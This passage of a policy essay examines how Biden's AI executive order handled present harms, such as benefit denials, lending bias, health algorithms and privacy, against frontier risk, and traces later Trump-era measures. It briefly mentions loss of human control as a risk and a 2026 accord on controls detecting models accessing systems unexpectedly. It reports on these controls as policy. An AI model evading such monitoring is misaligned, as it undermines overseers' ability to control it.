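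The Biden administration asked the Department of Health and Human Services for a plan to promote notice to recipients, regular checks for unjust denials, and appeals to human reviewers. The Agriculture Department's guidance had to cover similar appeals, enable audits of the logic behind individual decisions, and specify when states should notify the department that they were relying on automated systems.

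Unjust denials are hard to detect because many people never appeal. Suppose a system denies 10,000 applications, 200 people appeal and 120 of them win. A state that counted only successful appeals would put the error rate at 1.2%. If officials instead reviewed 500 random denials and found 50 mistakes, they would estimate an error rate of 10%, or about 1,000 wrongful denials.

The health and agriculture departments both published their documents on 29 April 2024. The health department explained how the budget office's new risk categories for federal AI applied to benefits, summarized existing rules and listed subjects for possible future guidance. The Agriculture Department set out principles for states using AI in nutrition programs. The documents were reasonable starting points, but they left much of the detail for later, and Biden had less than nine months left in office.

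Federal rules already entitled people to a hearing if a state denied or cut their food assistance or Medicaid. Section 7.2 could have added a way to find out that software had caused the problem and to correct it for everyone affected.

### The government's own AI

The Office of Management and Budget had more power over federal agencies than either department had over states. In March 2024 it issued memorandum M-24-10, which created a category called "rights-impacting" AI. The category covered AI whose output was a principal basis for a decision with a legal or similarly significant effect on someone's civil rights, privacy, equal opportunities or access to essential government services. It would normally include software that decided whether a veteran received a benefit.

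By 1 December 2024, agencies had to assess the impact of each rights-impacting system, test it in realistic conditions, monitor it and train the staff who used it. They also had to look for and reduce algorithmic discrimination, consult affected communities, notify people who received an adverse decision, and offer human review where practicable. An agency that could not comply had to stop using the system unless it got an extension or a waiver.

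This protected people more strongly than most of the guidance in sections 6 to 9, because it required officials to take specific steps by a deadline. But it applied only to federal agencies' own use of AI, excluding national security systems, so private landlords and state benefits offices had no duties under it.

The Trump administration replaced the memorandum with M-25-21 in April 2025. M-25-21 merges the rights and safety categories into one, "high-impact" AI, defined by a similar test based on significant effects. It still requires testing before use, impact assessments, monitoring, staff training, human oversight and a route to human review or appeal. It drops the separate requirements for agencies to look for algorithmic discrimination and to notify people after an adverse decision. Agencies were given until April 2026 to comply.

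A surprising amount therefore survived, given how sharply Trump had criticized Biden's approach. The loss of notice still matters, because people who don't know that AI contributed to a decision are less likely to challenge it on that ground.

### Robocalls, patient care and home loans

Some consumer protections associated with the order began before Biden signed it. They have fared differently since, depending mainly on whether they rest on a statute, a regulation or guidance.

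**AI voices in robocalls.** In January 2024 thousands of New Hampshire voters received calls that imitated Biden's voice and urged them not to vote in the state's primary. On 8 February the Federal Communications Commission ruled that an AI-generated voice is an "artificial" voice under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, so callers generally need the recipient's prior consent to use one. People who receive unlawful calls can sue for $500 per call, or up to $1,500 if the violation was deliberate.

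The commission's chair had proposed an inquiry into AI and robocalls a week before Biden signed the order, so the order at most encouraged the later ruling. Revoking the order did not cancel the ruling. But in June 2025 the Supreme Court held in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* that trial courts do not have to follow the commission's interpretation of this law. A judge could therefore disagree with the ruling, although a computer-generated voice seems a clear example of an artificial one.

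In May 2024 the health department published a rule under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in health programs that receive federal money. Hospitals and other covered organizations must make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, sex, age or similar characteristics to support care decisions, and then to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them.

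An older formula for kidney function multiplied Black patients' results by about 1.16, making their kidneys appear healthier. Patients generally need a result of 20 or below to start accumulating time on the transplant waiting list. The formula would raise a Black patient's result from 18 to about 21, which could delay that start.

The department had proposed the rule in August 2022, more than a year before the order. The duty concerning these tools took effect in May 2025, after the order's revocation. A federal court struck down the rule's gender-identity provisions that October but left this duty in place. The department would need a new rulemaking to repeal the duty.

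**Lending and appraisal models.** An automated valuation model estimates what a home is worth. Suppose a bank lends up to 80% of a home's value and a model values a $300,000 house at $270,000. The largest possible loan falls from $240,000 to $216,000, and the buyer needs another $24,000. If the model undervalues homes more often in Black neighborhoods, fewer people there can buy or refinance.

In 2010, Congress told regulators to set quality standards for models that estimate home values. Six agencies proposed a rule in June 2023. The order later encouraged two of them to act on biased valuations, and the six agencies completed the rule in 2024. It requires lenders to have controls that ensure confidence in the estimates, guard against data manipulation and conflicts of interest, test random samples and comply with nondiscrimination law. The rule took effect on 1 October 2025, even though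 the order had been revoked.

Other lending protections did not last. In 2024 the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which supervises the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, adopted a fair-lending rule that required them to certify their compliance. Cooley's *FHFA Repeals Fair Housing and Fair Lending Rule*, a law-firm briefing, reports that the agency has repealed the entire rule as legally unnecessary. In May 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withdrew guidance that lenders must explain rejections even when they use complex algorithms. That guidance also predated the order, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act still requires lenders to give reasons.

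### Differential privacy and personal data

Section 9 dealt partly with the technical problem of learning from personal data without exposing the people in it. Differential privacy addresses this problem in a measurable way, and a survey method called randomized response illustrates how it works.

Suppose researchers want to know how many people have missed a rent payment. Each person secretly flips a coin. If it lands heads, they answer truthfully. If it lands tails, they flip again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails, whatever the truth.

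Someone whose true answer is "yes" will report "yes" with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, while someone whose true answer is "no" will report "yes" with probability 1/4. A reported "yes" is therefore three times as likely from the first person as from the second, and a reported "no" is three times as likely from the second as from the first.

Differential privacy limits this ratio to e^ε, where e is about 2.718 and ε (epsilon) measures how much privacy a person could lose. Here e^ε = 3, so ε = ln 3, or about 1.1. A smaller epsilon means stronger privacy, and at zero the reported answer would reveal nothing about the person.

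This limits what anyone can learn from one answer. If a landlord thought there was a 10% chance that a tenant had missed a payment (odds of 1 to 9), a reported "yes" would raise it to 25% (odds of 3 to 9).

Researchers can still estimate the overall share. If a fraction *p* of people have missed a payment, the expected share of reported "yes" answers is *q* = 1/4 + *p*/2. Rearranging gives *p* = 2*q* − 1/2. So if 400 of 1,000 people report "yes", *q* is 0.4 and the estimate for *p* is 0.3.

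The coin flips make the results less accurate. On their own, they create a typical error of about 2.7 percentage points with 1,000 people and about 0.3 points with 100,000, so small groups get less reliable results or weaker privacy. Repeating a question also weakens privacy. If people answer the same question twice with fresh coin flips, the maximum ratio rises from 3 to 9 and epsilon doubles.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the government's technical standards agency, published draft guidelines for evaluating differential privacy guarantees in December 2023. It released the final version, SP 800-226, in March 2025, after Biden's deadline had passed and the order had been revoked. The guidelines help agencies check what an advertised epsilon covers. For example, a guarantee that protects one hospital visit is much weaker for a patient who has made ten. Agencies also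 need ordinary security, because differential privacy in published statistics does not stop someone from stealing the original records.

In February 2024, the National Science Foundation and the Energy Department launched the required research network on privacy-enhancing technologies to help researchers collaborate and develop standards. These technologies include homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on data without decrypting it, and federated learning, which trains a model without gathering everyone's data in one place. Such a network may produce useful tools over many years, but it could not protect anyone immediately.

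Biden's order told the Office of Management and Budget to identify agencies' purchases of personal data and review how they handled it, except where they used it for national security. Data brokers sell information such as the movements of people's phones, so an agency may be able to buy details that it would otherwise need a warrant to demand.

Section 9 produced a lasting technical standard but no new limit on the personal data that agencies could buy. The budget office asked for public comments on privacy impact assessments in January 2024, but it did not ask about purchased data until October. The second comment period closed on 16 December, five weeks before Biden left office without issuing new government-wide rules on these purchases.

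## Did the order strike the right balance between present harms and frontier risk?

People who wanted the US government to act on AI in 2023 disagreed about which dangers should take priority. AI-ethics advocates, mainly researchers and civil-society groups, put present harms first, meaning those caused by systems already in use, such as biased screening, wrongful benefit denials and intrusive monitoring. Safety-focused commentators put frontier risk first, meaning severe harm from the most capable models, including weapons misuse and loss of human control. Biden's order addressed both concerns, and most people in both groups welcomed it. Others thought he should have done much less.

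### What civil-rights groups asked for

On 3 August 2023, while the White House was preparing the order, nine organizations including the NAACP and Public Citizen wrote to Biden. According to the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Civil Rights, Tech Groups Call on Biden to Protect Public*, they asked him to make the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights binding on federal agencies, contractors and grant recipients. Agencies and contractors would have had to stop using systems that did not comply.

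Biden did part of this through the budget office's 2024 memorandum on federal agencies' own use of AI. The memorandum did not cover grant recipients, which is a large gap because they include state benefits offices, universities and many hospitals.

Four days after that letter, the research group Upturn and four other organizations sent more technical proposals. Upturn's *Advancing Anti-Discrimination Testing in an Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023) asked Biden to have agencies look for ways to "encourage or require" companies to test their systems regularly for discrimination. Companies would also have to search for less discriminatory models before and after putting a system into use.

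Upturn cited research suggesting that an equally accurate but less discriminatory model almost always exists. An employer that measures only accuracy has no reason to look for it. For example, an employer might have a choice of two résumé scorers, each correct for 90% of applicants. The first passes 50% of men and 30% of women, a ratio of 0.6. The second passes 46% of men and 40% of women, a ratio of about 0.87.

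Upturn also wanted a technology office in the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division. For decades the department has sent undercover testers to catch landlords who discriminate, and the new office would have developed similar tests for algorithms. The order did not create the office or require private companies to test for bias, though the division later hired a chief technologist.

Advocates were still fairly pleased. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, praised Biden for including labor, civil rights and privacy, and argued that nobody can handle AI's future risks "without adequately dealing with the present". Maya Wiley, head of the Leadership Conference, called the order "a real step forward" in *White House AI Executive Order Is Promising First Step*, but wanted Congress to pass a civil rights law covering unintentional harms to groups.

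The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law welcomed the order but said it did too little about harmful uses of AI by law enforcement, such as discriminatory facial recognition. The criticism was fair, since the Justice Department's report on the subject was nonbinding. In Scientific American's *Biden's Executive Order on AI Is a Good Start, Experts Say*, Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor at Emory University, said she would have liked more enforcement requirements on biased algorithms.

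### Harris's definition of safety

Vice President Kamala Harris tried to bring the two agendas together in London on 1 November 2023, the day before she attended a British summit on AI safety. In *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), she accepted that AI-enabled cyberattacks and bioweapons could endanger humanity and demanded global action. She also described an older man who loses his health plan because of a faulty algorithm, and asked, "is that not existential for him?" She asked the same about a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with deepfake photographs, and about the family of a young father wrongly imprisoned because of biased facial recognition. She argued that AI safety should cover "the full spectrum of AI risk".

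Harris was right that a harm can ruin someone's life without threatening anyone else's. But her definition doesn't help an official with only one team decide which of two problems to give it. People who put frontier risk first usually point to its scale. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher saw a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to outcomes such as human extinction. Even a 0.1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to eight million expected deaths.

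AI-ethics advocates reply that nobody can check such a probability, whereas investigators can find a wrongly rejected tenant and correct her record. They also doubt that frontier risk is the neglected problem, since AI companies like to talk about it.

### What safety-focused commentators thought of sections 6 to 9

The Washington Times (2023) reported that Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, liked the order's "heavy emphasis on testing and evaluating AI systems". "You can't manage what you can't measure," he wrote. His remark could apply equally to a hiring tool and to a model that might help someone make a weapon.

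Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On the Executive Order*, gave a much more detailed response. Mowshowitz, a blogger who worries about human extinction from AI, read the whole order and commented on it section by section. For him, the reporting requirement for frontier models was "the biggest game in the whole document". He was far less impressed by the rest:

- On workers, he found section 6 "highly mild and toothless", and expected workplace protections to leave workers worse off and speed up job losses.
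- On civil rights, he called the plans "all talk, although that is the first step". He feared that efforts to stop AI from disadvantaging disabled people would end in bans on useful tools.
- On health care, he saw a long list of topics with no indication of what the eventual rules would be.
- On privacy, he asked his readers whether they felt protected now.

Mowshowitz and the civil-rights groups therefore agreed that much of sections 6 to 9 was weak. The groups wanted binding rules instead, but he doubted that most such rules would help. He did not argue that these sections had weakened the order's provisions on frontier risk. His main complaint about the order as a whole was its definition of AI, which he thought could cover trivial software and miss systems that mattered.

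Others on the safety side wanted more from section 4. A reader replying to Mowshowitz's post thought the reporting threshold was unreasonably high for a rule that only required companies to tell the government what they were doing. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has called for something like drug approval for AI, pointed out in *First take on the White House Executive Order on AI* that a company could still release a clearly risky product after reporting the risks. He hoped for more that was "binding, with teeth".

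### The case that Biden went too far

NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, warned that "a knee-jerk reaction to wrap AI in red tape" could stall innovation and help China. It argued that existing laws already addressed many of the concerns. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told The Washington Times that Biden seemed ready to turn voluntary guidelines into a "back-door regulatory regime". Hardcore Software's *Regulating AI by Executive Order is the Real AI Risk* called the order premature and a case of regulatory capture, in which established companies shape the rules to keep out competitors. Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wanted the light-touch approach that the Clinton administration took to the early internet.

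NetChoice's argument is weak against sections 6 to 9, because nearly everything agencies produced under them restated existing law. It is stronger against section 4.2, where Biden used a wartime statute to demand reports from companies in peacetime. Even Mowshowitz, who supported the reports, disliked the use of that statute. Thierer also had a point about guidance, because firms do take it into account and the Labor Department issued its contractor guide without public comment.

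Conservative critics objected separately to the order's equity provisions. In the Washington Examiner's *What Biden's artificial intelligence executive order does on equity and diversity*, Gene Hamilton of America First Legal predicted "race-based government benefits, tax audits, and criminal prosecutions". The order called for none of these. It told agencies to prevent unlawful discrimination, which would include favoring one race over another.

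### Breadth and force

Present harms got four sections of the order, while frontier risk shared section 4 with subjects such as labeling AI-generated content. In *Reactions to the Executive Order*, Mowshowitz judged that almost the whole order concerned uses of AI, except section 4.2, which targeted the models themselves. He thought this exception was necessary because, if anyone can download and modify a very capable model, a rule against certain uses won't stop people willing to break it.

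AI-ethics advocates could reasonably complain that the order put stronger requirements on private companies for frontier risk than for present harms, since only frontier developers had to report to the government. But the order required nothing more of those developers than reporting, and Mowshowitz thought the threshold probably covered no model that existed at the time. The Commerce Department proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024 but never finalized it.

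The budget office's memorandum was arguably the strictest requirement to come out of the order, since it could force an agency to stop using an AI system. The rules were therefore stronger on present harms inside the government and on frontier risk outside it. This probably has more to do with the powers Biden had than with which danger he took more seriously.

### Did one agenda take staff, money or attention from the other?

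Okezue Bell and Marc Rotenberg, who wanted action on both kinds of risk, argued in The Hill's *The false choice holding up congressional action on AI* that rivalry between the two camps had delayed legislation. They also accused funders such as Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving, of "siphoning funding opportunities" from AI-ethics organizations, but gave no figures. However, Harris announced in London that ten philanthropies had committed an initial $200 million to causes including workers' rights and preventing discrimination. This shows that present harms could attract large donors, though it doesn't disprove the accusation.

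There is better evidence that people concerned with frontier risk had influence in Washington. Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Politico also reported that staff at the RAND Corporation, a research organization, gave the White House "substantial" written drafts, particularly for section 4, according to a letter to RAND on the Senate Commerce Committee's website. Ben Buchanan, who advised Biden on AI, has rejected claims of improper outside influence. He told the Washington Examiner, in *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*, that he "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff".

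Influence over section 4 doesn't show that sections 6 to 9 lost anything. To show displacement, critics would need an example of a civil-rights measure that officials dropped or delayed in favor of frontier work. The timing of the main documents is little evidence of this, since the contractor guide came out early and the housing guidance only two days late. Lawyers and civil-rights staff wrote these documents, and few of them would otherwise have been testing models for weapons risks.

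Competition for technical staff is more plausible. Daniel Ho, a Stanford professor, told Scientific American that fewer than 1% of people who earn AI doctorates go into government. The National Institute of Standards and Technology had to write both guidance on testing frontier models and guidelines on differential privacy, and it finished the privacy guidelines months late. Its workload may have caused the delay, but the delay alone isn't enough evidence of that.

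Critics of frontier-risk arguments have often claimed that talk of catastrophe distracts people from present harms. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, which *Big bang, low bar* discusses, urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday "when AI poses risks today". Hoes and Gilardi tested whether such talk does distract the public from present harms.

They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants saw five headlines, with short introductions, about existential risks from AI. Others saw headlines about immediate risks or about benefits, and a control group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that style would not affect the results. Participants rated how capable AI was of causing various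 harms, how likely the harms were, and how serious they would be.

The existential headlines made people more inclined to think AI could cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If they also distracted people, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen. The changes in those ratings were as follows:

| Rating of immediate harms | First measured | Repeated in June |
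|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (*p* < 0.01) | +0.12 (*p* = 0.22) |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 (*p* = 0.37) | +0.07 (*p* = 0.71) |
| Impact if they happened (1 to 10) | −0.42 (*p* = 0.051) | +0.11 (*p* = 0.67) |

The *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted these values because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests and the usual 5% cutoff, three or four would look significant by chance even if every hypothesis were false.

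The only rating that fell was in the May study, where people who had read the existential headlines thought immediate harms would have less impact. That result narrowly missed the cutoff for statistical significance and did not recur in the larger June study. Across the groups, participants also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones. This is good evidence against a strong distraction effect on individual readers, although five headlines are far less exposure than years of news coverage, and people who take paid online surveys may differ from the wider public.

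The experiments can't show how officials set priorities, because survey participants can rate every danger highly, while officials have a limited number of investigators to assign. Work on frontier risk could therefore displace civil-rights work at an agency even if nobody there became less worried about discrimination. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also concludes that the experiments leave questions about funding, expertise and regulatory attention unanswered.

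### Can the same tools serve both?

Testing, audits and incident reports can help address both present harms and frontier risk. Bell and Rotenberg wanted standards that would prevent discrimination and make auditing possible. Work on either problem requires outsiders to have access to a company's system and someone to have the authority to demand the results. A government that built up these powers for one purpose could use them for the other.

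The tests themselves have less in common, and a model could pass either one and fail the other. An auditor checking a hiring tool for bias needs applicants' demographic data and a record of whom the tool rejected. A tester checking whether a model could help make a weapon needs specialists in biology or chemistry and, ideally, access before release.

Incident reports also work better for some harms than others. A hospital may notice that an AI tool has missed a tumor and report it, and the order's health-care safety program was meant to collect such reports. A job applicant usually doesn't know that software rejected her, so she is unlikely to report it. For frontier risk, reports of near misses could be very useful, but a report made after a catastrophe comes too late to prevent it.

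In *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"* (2023), Brian Chen, policy director of the research institute Data & Society, objected to grouping present harms and frontier risk under the label "AI safety". He feared that campaigners would be left with "technical auditing, evaluation, and risk mitigation" and lose the chance to challenge how companies extract data and weaken workers' power. He compared this with the Truman administration, which presented protection from racist mobs as a right to safety from "lawless violence". Drawing on the political scientist Naomi Murakawa, he argued that this framing led to better-run police bureaucracies and eventually helped to fill prisons.

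The historical comparison is weak, but later events partly support Chen's argument. Trump's replacement for the budget office memorandum kept the testing requirement but dropped the separate duty to look for algorithmic discrimination, which was the part civil-rights groups cared about. An audit requirement protects those groups' interests better if it explicitly requires measuring discrimination.

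### How the balance shifted after revocation

Trump at first rejected both agendas. *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026) recounts that he called the requirement to share safety-test results one of Biden's "radical practices" and then took a hands-off approach to the industry. Federal agencies withdrew much of their civil-rights guidance and turned against disparate-impact claims.

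The government took up frontier risk again in 2026. In June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which called for a voluntary framework for examining the most capable models up to 30 days before release. It states that nothing in it authorizes "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". It also provides for a government benchmark of dangerous capabilities. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, considers this benchmark a sturdier basis for reviewing models than Biden's order offered. A commentator in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing prior to frontier* called the order a fairly major win for the administration's safety contingent, but also a mistake that prepared the way for licensing.

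Even without a licensing law, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic that same month to shut off its Fable 5 model, and access returned only after 19 days, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. The council complained that the United States had no clear, public process for such restrictions. Section 4.2 of Biden's order had given the department no comparable power to stop a release.

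The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in August but didn't publish it. In October, outsiders still didn't know which models it covered, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an article in the legal publication Lawfare. The Center for American Progress described the framework as voluntary "in name only" in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The center had signed the August 2023 civil-rights letter, so at least one of the letter's signatories was also interested in how the government handled frontier models.

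On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed an accord with Trump on safety controls. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Trump unveils AI task force* that the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission would lead the related task force. Biden had only been able to encourage the commission to protect consumers from AI, but its chairman now had a leading role in overseeing the most advanced models.

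In December, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to dates for carrying out the accord. A Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, lists them:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to have its own safety team and an outside auditor checking its models.
- By the same day, the companies are to announce a process for controls that check whether models access computer systems in unexpected ways.
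- By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum standards for those controls, and will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance.

The accord is nonbinding, as Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) notes, so it has no more legal force than the Labor Department's principles for employers. But officials are meeting AI companies to set deadlines for frontier safety, while other parts of the same administration are removing the rules and records that help people prove discrimination. None of the dates above concerns biased decisions, wages or personal data.

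### Opposition to blocking state AI laws

With so little federal protection left, both camps had reason to defend state laws. Executive Order 14365 of December 2025 threatened states with lawsuits over those laws and the loss of some federal funding. In *The Leadership Conference Denounces Executive Order Blocking State and Local AI Laws*, Wiley said her coalition could "never support a ban on local protections" while federal safeguards were missing. On the day Trump signed the order, the Leadership Conference held a press briefing with the Democratic attorneys general of New York and New Jersey and the head of the Lawyers' Committee. It had earlier led 60 civil-rights organizations against a similar ban in Congress, which the Senate rejected 99 to 1.

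People concerned with frontier risk also opposed that ban. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued against it in the *New York Times* in June 2025. Safety-focused groups had state laws to protect, including California's 2025 law on frontier developers. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that nonprofits tied to effective altruism, a movement whose donors fund much frontier-risk work, had championed some state safeguards. On the other side, investors and technology executives funded a political group linked to a $10 million campaign for a single national AI policy.

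The two camps were therefore on the same side, though they seem to have voiced their opposition separately rather than as a formal alliance. They also want different things from Congress. Wiley called for an AI Civil Rights Act, while Amodei has asked for testing and risk assessments at frontier labs. A federal bill could still divide them if it gave one camp its protections but overrode the state laws the other relied on.
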